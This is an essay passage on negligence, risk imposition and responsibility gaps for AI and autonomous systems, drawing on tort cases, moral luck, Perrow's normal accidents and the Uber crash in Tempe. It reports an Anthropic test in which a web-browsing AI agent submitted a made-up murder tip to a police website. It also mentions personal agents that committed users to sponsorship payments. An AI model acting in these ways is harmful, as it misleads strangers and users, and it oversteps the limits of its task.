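This rule requires the person who imposes a risk to justify it to whoever bears it, which seems right. But "system" can be defined so broadly that a company could defend almost any product by pointing out that its critics also benefit from railways and antibiotics. The rule is more useful for a specific practice, such as Anthropic's test. The people who ran the websites had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from it directly. Anthropic's best defence would be that such tests make later models safer for everyone, including the police. That is a real benefit, but testing on copies of the pages might have achieved much of it without involving strangers.

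Compensation can make an exchange fairer. Endörfer argues that prohibiting very beneficial activities because they sometimes hurt people would mean losing a great deal, and that a duty to compensate those people is likely to be a large part of any compromise. If so, a company that intends to leave its victims to pay for their own injuries has a weaker case for taking the risk.

### How lawyers establish negligence

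Under the law of negligence, people may do useful things that endanger others, but they must take enough care. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, gives the example of a doctor who fails to do this when she prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it.

To win damages for an allergic reaction to a prescribed drug, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, which is easy for a patient and often harder for a stranger. The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable doctor would have foreseen, as an allergic reaction is. The doctor must have taken less care than a reasonable doctor would, perhaps by not reading the patient's notes, and that lack of care must have caused the harm. If nobody had discovered the allergy, it would not have been in the notes, and the doctor would have prescribed the drug even after reading them.

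The doctor can be negligent without having had the danger in mind. If she had known of it and gone ahead, she might have been reckless, and criminal courts treat recklessness as a separate mental element. Some philosophers doubt that it is fair to blame people for negligence when they simply did not think. Hart imagined two people standing over a broken vase. One says he just didn't think, and the other replies that he should have. Hart thought it could be fair to punish such a person if he had the normal ability to think before acting and to recognise danger, and a fair opportunity to use it.

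Joseph Raz discussed a driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front. The driver did not forget for a reason, so theories that base responsibility on guidance by reasons have trouble with the case. Raz held him responsible because remembering the brakes was within his "domain of secure competence", the range of things he can do without much effort. If he had early dementia, remembering them would fall outside that domain.

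Greenberg objects that both accounts explain why the driver could have done better but not why his lapse reflects badly on him. He thinks blame also requires that the lapse show ill will or too little concern for others. Whoever wrote the instructions for Anthropic's test could certainly have thought about web forms, so Hart and Raz could hold that person responsible for leaving them out. Greenberg would also want to know whether the omission showed too little concern for others. The instructions did forbid purchases and destructive messages, which suggests that the writer had some concern for outsiders but left the list incomplete. However, a company has less excuse than a forgetful driver, because it can require somebody to answer "what could this do to strangers?" before every launch.

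### The barge and the Hand formula

The US appeals judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to say how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew retied the barge's lines, and soon afterwards it and five other barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke away and later made up a story to explain his absence.

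The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault because the attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if she did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime traffic was heavy, but also that an attendant must be able to leave the barge at times. He held only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

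Hand's formula, as he stated it, compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected harm. It should use only the harm that the precaution would prevent, which can be much less. In his own case, Hand thought that the tug's crew would have ignored the attendant if he had complained about the lines. An attendant on board would therefore not have stopped the barge from breaking away, though he could have stopped it from sinking.

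Suppose a company can run a check before it releases a system. The check costs 40,000 and cuts the chance of a 5,000,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%.

expected loss without the check = 0.02 × 5,000,000 = 100,000

expected loss with the check = 0.005 × 5,000,000 = 25,000

expected saving = 100,000 − 25,000 = 75,000

Under Hand's test, leaving out the check is negligent because the check costs 40,000 and reduces the expected loss by 75,000. If it cost 90,000, leaving it out would not be negligent, because the cost is compared with that reduction and not with the full expected loss of 100,000. Now suppose the company could remove the remaining risk for another 40,000. That would reduce the expected loss by only 25,000, so the company would not be negligent if it left the risk in place, even though one release in 200 would still end in a loss of 5,000,000.

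The same figures also affect whether a victim can prove causation. Out of 200 releases without the check, about four end in a loss, and the check would have prevented three of them, so a victim can show that the missing check probably caused the harm. If the check had cut the chance of a loss only from 2% to 1.1%, the company would still have been negligent to skip it, because it would have saved 45,000, more than its cost. But it would have prevented only 45% of the losses, and civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so a victim with no other evidence would lose every time.

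Hansson gives a medical example of the same difficulty. A chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people fall ill, ten of whom would have done so anyway, and no one can tell which ten. An AI system that slightly raises the rate of wrongly refused loans may likewise harm people whom nobody can identify. The Law Gazette reports that English legal experts have warned that "liability gaps" may appear where people cannot prove what an autonomous system's decision caused.

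The numbers in Hand's formula are also hard to know. In 1949 Hand wrote that attempts to quantify these factors "are illusory", because statistics on the probability of harm are never available. But *Operational Agency* argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that the formula needs, and that a victim's lawyers can demand to see them. This might tempt developers to build systems that record less. The article also treats a developer's failure to test a system against hostile attacks as strong evidence of negligence.

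A deeper objection is that the formula is a version of the expected-benefit rule that Hansson rejects. It lets a company save itself 40,000 by exposing a stranger to a slightly smaller expected loss. Its defenders can reply that it at least makes the company count the stranger's losses as its own, which is more than many companies would do unprompted. But a company can meet the formula's standard of care in an activity without showing that it should have undertaken the activity at all.

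### Ten errors in a million decisions

Suppose that a system makes a million decisions, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error in each.

expected errors = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that the total will be between 5 and 15. The company deploying the system can forecast the number of errors fairly well, even though it can't say which decisions will go wrong.

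It would be odd for the company to defend itself by saying that each error was unpredictable. Hansson compares two safety-belt policies, one leading to 300 road deaths a year in a region and the other to 400. Nobody can name the extra hundred people in advance, but whoever chooses the second policy knows that more people will die. Likewise, the company can say that it did not target its victims, because it did not know who they would be, but this does not answer the complaint that it accepted ten serious errors too lightly.

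Whether the company acted wrongly depends on what else it could have done. If it expects about ten errors and each does 50,000 worth of harm, the expected harm is 500,000. A review that costs 200,000 and catches half the errors would save 250,000, so the company should pay for it. If no worthwhile precaution is left and the people at risk get a fair share of the benefits, the company may have done nothing wrong, even though about ten people will suffer. In that case the quality of its decision excuses it, and the unpredictability of the harm has very little to do with it.

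The figure of 99.995% assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for software because copies of one model share its flaws. A flaw might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing up during the whole run, but spoil 10,000 decisions if it does. The expected number of errors would still be ten, yet there would be a 99.9% chance of none. A company that looked only at the average would treat this system as no more or less dangerous than one with independent errors, and it would learn almost nothing about the shared flaw from a long spell without errors.

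Someone also has to estimate the rate of serious errors. Testers need about 300,000 independent trials without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and the test cases must resemble the ones the system will meet. A company that has run only 1,000 trials without a serious error can rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000, but a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still mean 3,000 errors over a million decisions. The company therefore does not know that the risk it imposes is small, and it would be careless to act as if it did.

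### Moral luck

If we judge people by the risks they impose, we should judge two people who impose the same risk alike, even if only one of them causes harm. This is awkward, as an example in Thomas Nagel's "Moral Luck" (1979) shows. A lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked, and a child runs into the road. If the brakes fail and the child dies, the driver will blame himself terribly. If no child had appeared, he would have been guilty of the same neglect but hardly thought about it. Nagel pointed out that we normally think people should not be judged for what they cannot control, and the driver could not control where the child ran. Yet most of us judge the two cases very differently.

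One can argue that people deserve blame for the risk they create, whether or not it leads to harm. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible views, she has still wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk makes a similar point with a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If nobody reinforces it and it happens to hold, few people would conclude that leaving it alone was the right decision.

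On this view, the outcome of a person's act changes what they owe, and perhaps what they should feel, but not how blameworthy they are. Michael Zimmerman argues that an unlucky driver who hits someone is responsible for more things than an equally careless driver who doesn't, but not to a greater degree. If so, we must either blame lucky drivers far more than we do or unlucky ones far less. Many people find this hard to accept, and negligence law works differently, since a victim can claim only for harm that actually happened.

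Luck has less influence on the total harm when there are many independent decisions. It determines nearly everything for a driver who skips one brake check, but a company that makes a million independent decisions, each with a one in 100,000 chance of harming someone, will harm about ten people. Luck matters more again when all copies of a system share a flaw, because their decisions are no longer independent. It also matters when a spam filter happens to catch a false murder tip. The filter reduced the harm in Philadelphia, but it did not make Anthropic's test more careful.

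### Harms that nobody imagined

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and did great damage. The wharf's owners sued, and the trial judge found that the defendants could not have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for such cases, held that they were not liable for the fire, because the only foreseeable kind of damage was the fouling of the wharf.

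Two years later, a House of Lords case showed that liability can depend on how broadly judges define a kind of harm. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a lamp may obviously burn a child who plays with it. The judges thought the unusual way the burns happened did not matter.

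Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described, so a defendant will describe it narrowly and a victim broadly. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a language model would invent a murder witness on a police website. But anyone who has used such models knows that they make things up, and anyone who sends one to random web pages should expect some to have forms. False information reaching a stranger who may rely on it was therefore a foreseeable kind of harm. There is no rule for choosing the right level of description. At the broadest level, "the system might do something bad", every harm is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing.

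A better reply is that people have a duty to look for dangers as well as to avoid the ones they notice. The *Wagon Mound* illustrates this too. When the owners of two damaged ships brought their own case with different evidence, the Privy Council found in 1966 that the ship's engineer should have realised there was a small risk of fire. A reasonable person may ignore a small risk if avoiding it is expensive, but stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

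Some precautions also work against dangers nobody has thought of. A company can release a system to a few users first, limit what it can access, watch what it does and keep a way to stop it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, and faster checks would have helped against many other surprises. But if a company searched properly for dangers and prepared to stop the system, and the harm was still of a kind nobody could reasonably have imagined, this argument no longer applies and no one is to blame.

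### Accidents without a faulty decision

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters do not result from anyone's bad decision. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that its operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely does much damage elsewhere. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that in such systems small failures would eventually combine into a large one. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are necessarily frequent.

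Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because other instruments suggested that there was too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. An official commission put much of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied that their actions made sense given what they could see, and that the mistakes were obvious only to people who already knew the valve was open. Adding safety devices does not easily solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

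Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained organisations run complicated and dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Scott Sagan then studied the US nuclear arsenal and found a worrying number of close calls despite its good safety record, which he thought supported Perrow's theory. The dispute is hard to settle because a theory that predicts rare accidents is consistent with many years without one. Perrow thought that true normal accidents were uncommon, and attributed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, for instance, to management failures.

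Even if Perrow was right, someone may still be able to answer for a normal accident. If a design makes disaster likely in the long run, deciding to build it means accepting that disaster. For this reason, Perrow wanted some technologies abandoned, including nuclear power. People usually also choose how tightly a system is coupled. Suppose one AI agent drafts an order, another approves it and a third pays, all within two seconds. Each agent may work as intended, and the company may still buy 40,000 chairs it doesn't need. An hour's delay before large payments would give somebody time to notice. It is fair to ask whoever decided on immediate payment to explain that choice, even if no single step was faulty.

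Perrow's argument does make it harder to assign blame in one respect, because the person who chose the coupling may not have known about the complexity, and no one may have been in charge of the combination. A company that combines several firms' agents creates risks that none of those firms could have tested for, so it has a stronger duty than they do to test the combined system.

### Reasonable care for AI agents

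Lawyers have begun to apply these ideas to agents that no one can fully test. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement on AI and English law on July 7, 2026. The statement does not bind courts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel found "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot cover harm from AI. The panel also warned professionals that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

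Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception could be very narrow or very broad. The taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft meant this to include an unpredictable relation between input and output. A company that knowingly deploys an unpredictable system has reason to expect that it will sometimes act in ways nobody predicted. But if general unpredictability made every act foreseeable, the exception would never apply, and negligence would amount to liability without fault.

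Jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards, Jorge Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*. His advice to document risk controls is sensible, because jurors will already know what the agent did, and a record from before the accident is the best protection against hindsight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects the opposite problem, that victims will struggle to prove foreseeability when agents cause harm in ways that are hard to predict.

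*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also expects developers to argue that even large risks are small compared with the benefits of agents. This misuses the Hand formula. The burden of a precaution is what one loses by taking it, and a developer who adds a confirmation step before payments doesn't lose the benefits of AI. The argument would be relevant only if withholding the agent altogether were the only adequate precaution. Following industry standards is a better defence, though the article notes that accepted practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny".

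Several writers want to stop asking what a reasonable developer would have done and use a test that is easier to apply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) questions whether judges can apply an open standard such as reasonable care to an AI system's decisions. It proposes requiring the system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, with regulators raising the standard as AI improves. It argues that employers already accept the risk of an employee going rogue, and that users of AI would accept a similar risk. But copies of a model, unlike employees, might all go rogue on the same day because they share a flaw.

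*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a moving standard that Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2025. An AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone who does the task, human or machine. Suppose people do 80% of a job and make 10 serious errors per 100,000 cases, while AI systems do the rest and make 5. The average is 9, so a system that makes 8 passes. Once AI does 80% of the work, the average falls to 6 and the same system fails. A court can apply this standard without understanding how the system works, and the standard rewards improvement. However, it would excuse a system with a good average even if a cheap check could have prevented its few errors, whereas the Hand formula would not.

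*Acting with AI* (2026) focuses on design instead of results. Its "Reasonable Agent Standard" would require developers to build in checks that an action fits the user's constraints, requests for confirmation, and logs for reconstructing where an agent began to drift from its task. The proposal is based partly on reports of personal agents that committed their users to large sponsorship payments. An auditor can verify the required features without predicting anything, but they mainly protect the person who delegates. Anthropic's test was automatic and had no user to ask for confirmation, and asking somebody else to confirm would have done little for the police.

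None of these tests would eliminate the risk. Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot prevent agents from harming third parties. A company that pays 40,000 for the check and takes no further precaution still imposes an expected loss of 25,000, and negligence law leaves that loss with whoever suffers it. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would make the company pay, even though nobody deserves blame for the harm.

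## Would it be bad if nobody could be blamed?

Even after a company has paid the victim under strict liability, something else could be missing if nobody is to blame. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) recounts that in 1979 someone at IBM wrote on a presentation slide that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Some philosophers agree that a machine shouldn't decide if nobody can be held responsible, others think the lack of a responsible party is harmless, and a few think it can be a good thing. To compare these views, one has to grant that some harms done by machines leave nobody to blame.

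### Less reason to be careful

People who expect to be blamed for an accident have a reason to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that designers and operators who can legitimately escape blame will take less care.

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that this fear misunderstands when a responsibility gap can occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong. If it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame, and even more so if she knew the risk was high or wanted people to get hurt. A gap can therefore occur only where everyone took reasonable care and meant no harm, so careless people have as much reason to fear blame as before.

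Königs is right about who deserves blame, but incentives depend on who actually gets blamed. He accepts that it is hard to say how much care the maker of an unpredictable machine should take, and that people will sometimes blame the wrong person or let a guilty one off. A careless company can exploit this. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone puts a technology between themselves and a decision so that others stop demanding an explanation of bad results. One of their examples is Facebook, which promised changes after its automated system helped advertisers run anti-Semitic advertisements, but used the system's complexity as an excuse when asked about what had already happened.

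Fear of blame also gives a company no reason to take more than reasonable care, for instance by using a risky system less often. But the same is true when a company uses ordinary equipment, such as lorries and ladders.

### What victims are missing

A victim can get an explanation even when nobody is at fault, since engineers can explain a crash that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but an apology is harder to get. Dane Leigh Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) summarises the philosopher Miranda Fricker's view that blame aims to make a wrongdoer feel remorse, so that both sides come to see the wrong in the same way. If nobody did wrong, nobody's view needs to change. The victim still misses out on a valuable apology, but nobody is withholding it from her, and anyone who falsely confessed in order to give her one would be deceiving her.

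Sparrow thought that an army shows contempt for its enemies if it kills them without anyone being responsible. Königs answers that the main rules for fighting justly are to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow or break these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. He adds that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up a monument to the people its weapons killed.

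The monument is not very convincing, because a family that wants to know why their son died will learn nothing from it. Königs is more convincing when he says that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, it would be strange to choose a deadlier weapon so that somebody could stand trial.

### The retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), was concerned more with people's wish to punish than with compensation for victims, which he thought strict liability or insurance could provide fairly easily. When a machine has done the harm, people still look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, but there may not be one. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap.

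He had some evidence that the wish is strong. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, even if they say they care more about deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, fines for banks did not satisfy a public that wanted individual bankers punished. But most of this evidence is about human offenders, so it does not show how angry people will stay once they learn that no human was at fault.

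Perhaps people could take their anger out on the machine. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In one experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more independently, but less when it explained what it was doing. In another, people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. Neither a robot's looks nor its explanations should affect whether it deserves blame. A company could exploit these tendencies by building machines that draw blame away from itself.

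People may instead direct their anger at a scapegoat, perhaps a senior manager or the person supervising the machine. Danaher considers holding executives responsible for their machines as commanders are for their troops, and gives the example of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed Yamashita in 1946 for atrocities his soldiers had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A similarly strict rule for executives might satisfy the public by punishing people who did not deserve it. Danaher also fears that people will stop trusting the courts if they never find a culprit, and may even take revenge themselves.

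Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, can reply that nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, because he worries about what frustrated people will do. Steven Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, tries to undermine the wish to punish by arguing that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to what anyone deserves. Königs finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness in the world just so that people have someone to blame. These are good reasons not to look for a culprit, but people who don't accept them may still punish a scapegoat.

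### Champagne's objection

Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), argues that Königs cannot consistently say that responsibility gaps exist but are nothing to worry about. A hurricane far out at sea may not trouble anyone, but a calamity must, because the word means something bad. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" also implies something bad, so a situation that nobody has reason to mind would not be a responsibility gap.

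This does not refute Königs, who uses the term more narrowly. On his definition, there is a gap when a machine's autonomy means that nobody is responsible for what it does, which leaves open whether gaps are bad. He noted that if badness were part of the definition, he would say that there are no gaps. His view of the harms would be the same under either definition.

Champagne also argues that if the ability to assign responsibility is good, the inability to assign it must be bad. But this ability is good because it lets us hold guilty people responsible, and a court that acquits everyone when there was no crime has not failed to do that.

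His argument about carelessness is more substantial. If a machine is truly autonomous, he says, its makers cannot foresee or limit what it does, so it is pointless to ask them to take more care, and Königs's engineer is not to blame after all. Champagne compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose where to fly. It might be unfair to blame a police officer for where one of these bullets went. But one could still blame whoever issued the gun, and Champagne suggests that nobody should issue one. He wants companies to consider not releasing such machines, which makes sense only if a company can be right or wrong to release them.

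### Could it be better to have nobody to blame?

By 2022 Danaher had come to see a benefit in responsibility gaps. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns choices in which every option violates a real obligation. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may feel guilty whichever she chooses. She can tell herself that the choice was not so hard, live with the guilt, or leave the choice to a colleague, who may then suffer in her place. A machine feels no distress, as far as anyone can tell, so delegating to it could relieve the doctor without burdening anyone else. But she gets this relief only if people do not trace the decision back to her.

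Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are just as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that it can be right to appoint an arbitrator, and that the point is to separate the decision to appoint one from the ruling. The comparison is imperfect because an arbitrator is a person who can explain the ruling and take the blame for a bad one. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how a triage system should treat a patient's age, and so makes the tragic choice for thousands of patients at once.

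Refusing to delegate may not leave anyone blameless either. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US military education centre, argues that a commander who rejects an AI system that could have spared civilians accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety".

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring (2023) see some value in responsibility gaps even where no choice is tragic. They imagine a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who gets financial aid, where both would make the same errors. In their view, the government has a reason to prefer the system, because being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life go worse, even if nobody finds out and the person feels no guilt. If your daughter and someone else had injured each other in a fight, and nobody would ever learn who started it, you would still hope, for your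 daughter's sake, that it was not her.

The officials might also lose the good of being responsible for correct decisions, but Munch and colleagues argue that avoiding wrongs can matter more. Suppose a recruiter gains 10 points for each correct decision and loses 10 for each wrong one. A recruiter who makes two correct decisions scores 20, and so does one who makes three correct decisions and rejects one candidate out of racial prejudice, but most people would rather be responsible for the first set of decisions.

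That example is persuasive mostly because it involves prejudice. Misreading a form hardly ruins an official's own life, and if her mistake is blameless, she has done no wrong that a machine could have prevented. Munch and colleagues claim only that the gap counts in the system's favour, and that other considerations may outweigh it. An obvious one is that the people wrongly refused aid are no better off, and may have lost an official they could complain to.

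### Accepting responsibility by declaration

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that somebody could volunteer to fill the gap. A person of high standing, such as a senior commander, could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. She would need no causal link to a particular killing beyond this agreement. In return, they say, she would enjoy the prestige of her office.

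The commander would have a strong reason to be careful about which weapons she accepted, and she would have had the chance to refuse. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it. A man who offers to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent of his brother's crime. If the commander did everything she should have done, punishing her would make her a scapegoat, even though she had volunteered.

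Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects this proposal but keeps the idea of a declaration. Patients can make an operation permissible just by consenting to it. Kiener thinks that certain people can likewise make themselves answerable for what an AI system does by saying that they take responsibility, before or after the harm. This does not make them liable to blame or punishment, and he concedes that even the effect on answerability may be limited.

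Kiener's proposal is more plausible because it concerns what a person must do next. People create duties for themselves by making promises, and they can promise to answer questions. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they have already done, which no declaration can change. If a manager at Anthropic had taken responsibility for the Philadelphia tip in Kiener's sense, they would have owed the police a full account of it without being guilty of lying to them. But the police would still have depended on somebody volunteering, and on how much that person knew.

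### The lorry driver's regret

In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver is connected to the death without having to make any declaration. Williams used the example to explain agent-regret, the kind of regret people feel about something they themselves did, even by accident. A passenger in the cab may be horrified, but the driver will feel differently because he hit the child. Other people will rightly try to persuade him that it was not his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver may also want to make amends himself, and feel that a payment from his insurer is not enough.

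Unlike guilt, agent-regret does not imply that the person did wrong. It therefore suggests how someone could be specially connected to a harm without being to blame for it. Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, relies on a similar connection, which he calls moral entanglement. He argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. This responsibility is vicarious, meaning it is for something another agent or process did. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but they ought to apologise and make sure the window is repaired. Goetze's designers have a duty whether they want it or not, unlike Kiener's volunteers, who can decide whether to make themselves answerable.

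The connection is weaker for most designers than for the driver. Few people would expect the engineers who designed the lorry to feel what the driver feels. Goetze could answer that the lorry went where the driver steered it, while the designers of an autonomous system helped shape the process that made the choice. This difference is real, but it applies mainly to the people who most influenced the system's behaviour.

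### If nobody ever deserves blame

Some philosophers, including Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, believe that nobody has ever deserved blame for anything, with or without a machine. They reject what Pereboom calls basic desert, the idea that people can deserve blame just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. Galen Strawson gave a well-known argument for this view in 1994. He argued that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for the way they are. That would require them to have chosen it, but their choice would have depended on what they were like before, and so on without end. Defenders of blame such as Fischer and Ravizza reply that responsibility doesn't require people to have created themselves.

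If the sceptics are right, a murderer no more deserves to suffer than a careful engineer whose machine has killed somebody. The lack of a deserving culprit is then nothing new, and machines only make it easier to notice. Gogoshin, who shares the sceptics' criticism of blame without relying on their theory of free will, concludes that AI threatens nothing about responsibility that is worth protecting. What matters is that people behave responsibly and less harm is done. Danaher saw an opportunity for opponents of retribution, because harm done by machines might make the public more willing to consider other responses.

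Sceptics can still require companies to prevent harm, explain it and compensate for it, since none of these duties depends on anyone deserving to suffer. They have more trouble explaining why it is wrong to punish a scapegoat, since they think real culprits don't deserve punishment either. They can say that punishing careful people gives others less reason to be careful, but a company that expected punishment for every accident might take even more care.

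## Can the person supervising a machine carry the responsibility?

Companies and governments that delegate decisions to machines often promise to keep a human in charge. If somebody watches the machine and can stop it, there seems to be a person to hold responsible. A self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had such a supervisor, and she is the only person a court has convicted over the death.

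### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing was approaching her at about 44 miles an hour. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

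| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
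| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm; plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them. By the time the software registered an emergency, it could have prevented the crash only by braking harder than its limit allowed. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait a second in such cases, because they feared false alarms and expected the operator to step in. But the car did not alert the operator when that second began. It also would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

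The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided hitting her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

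Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. Her lawyers later said the show had only been playing in the background and she had been reading work messages on a company phone.

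The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash. Vasquez therefore had control in the sense that matters for blame. She could have watched the road, she knew watching it was her job, and company policy prohibited using a phone at the wheel.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Vasquez began her training under the old arrangement. By the night of the crash, she had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving.

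People are badly suited to supervising automation because, as the NTSB explains, they get worse at noticing a machine's failures the less often it fails, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber had reason to know that its operators' attention wandered. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash.

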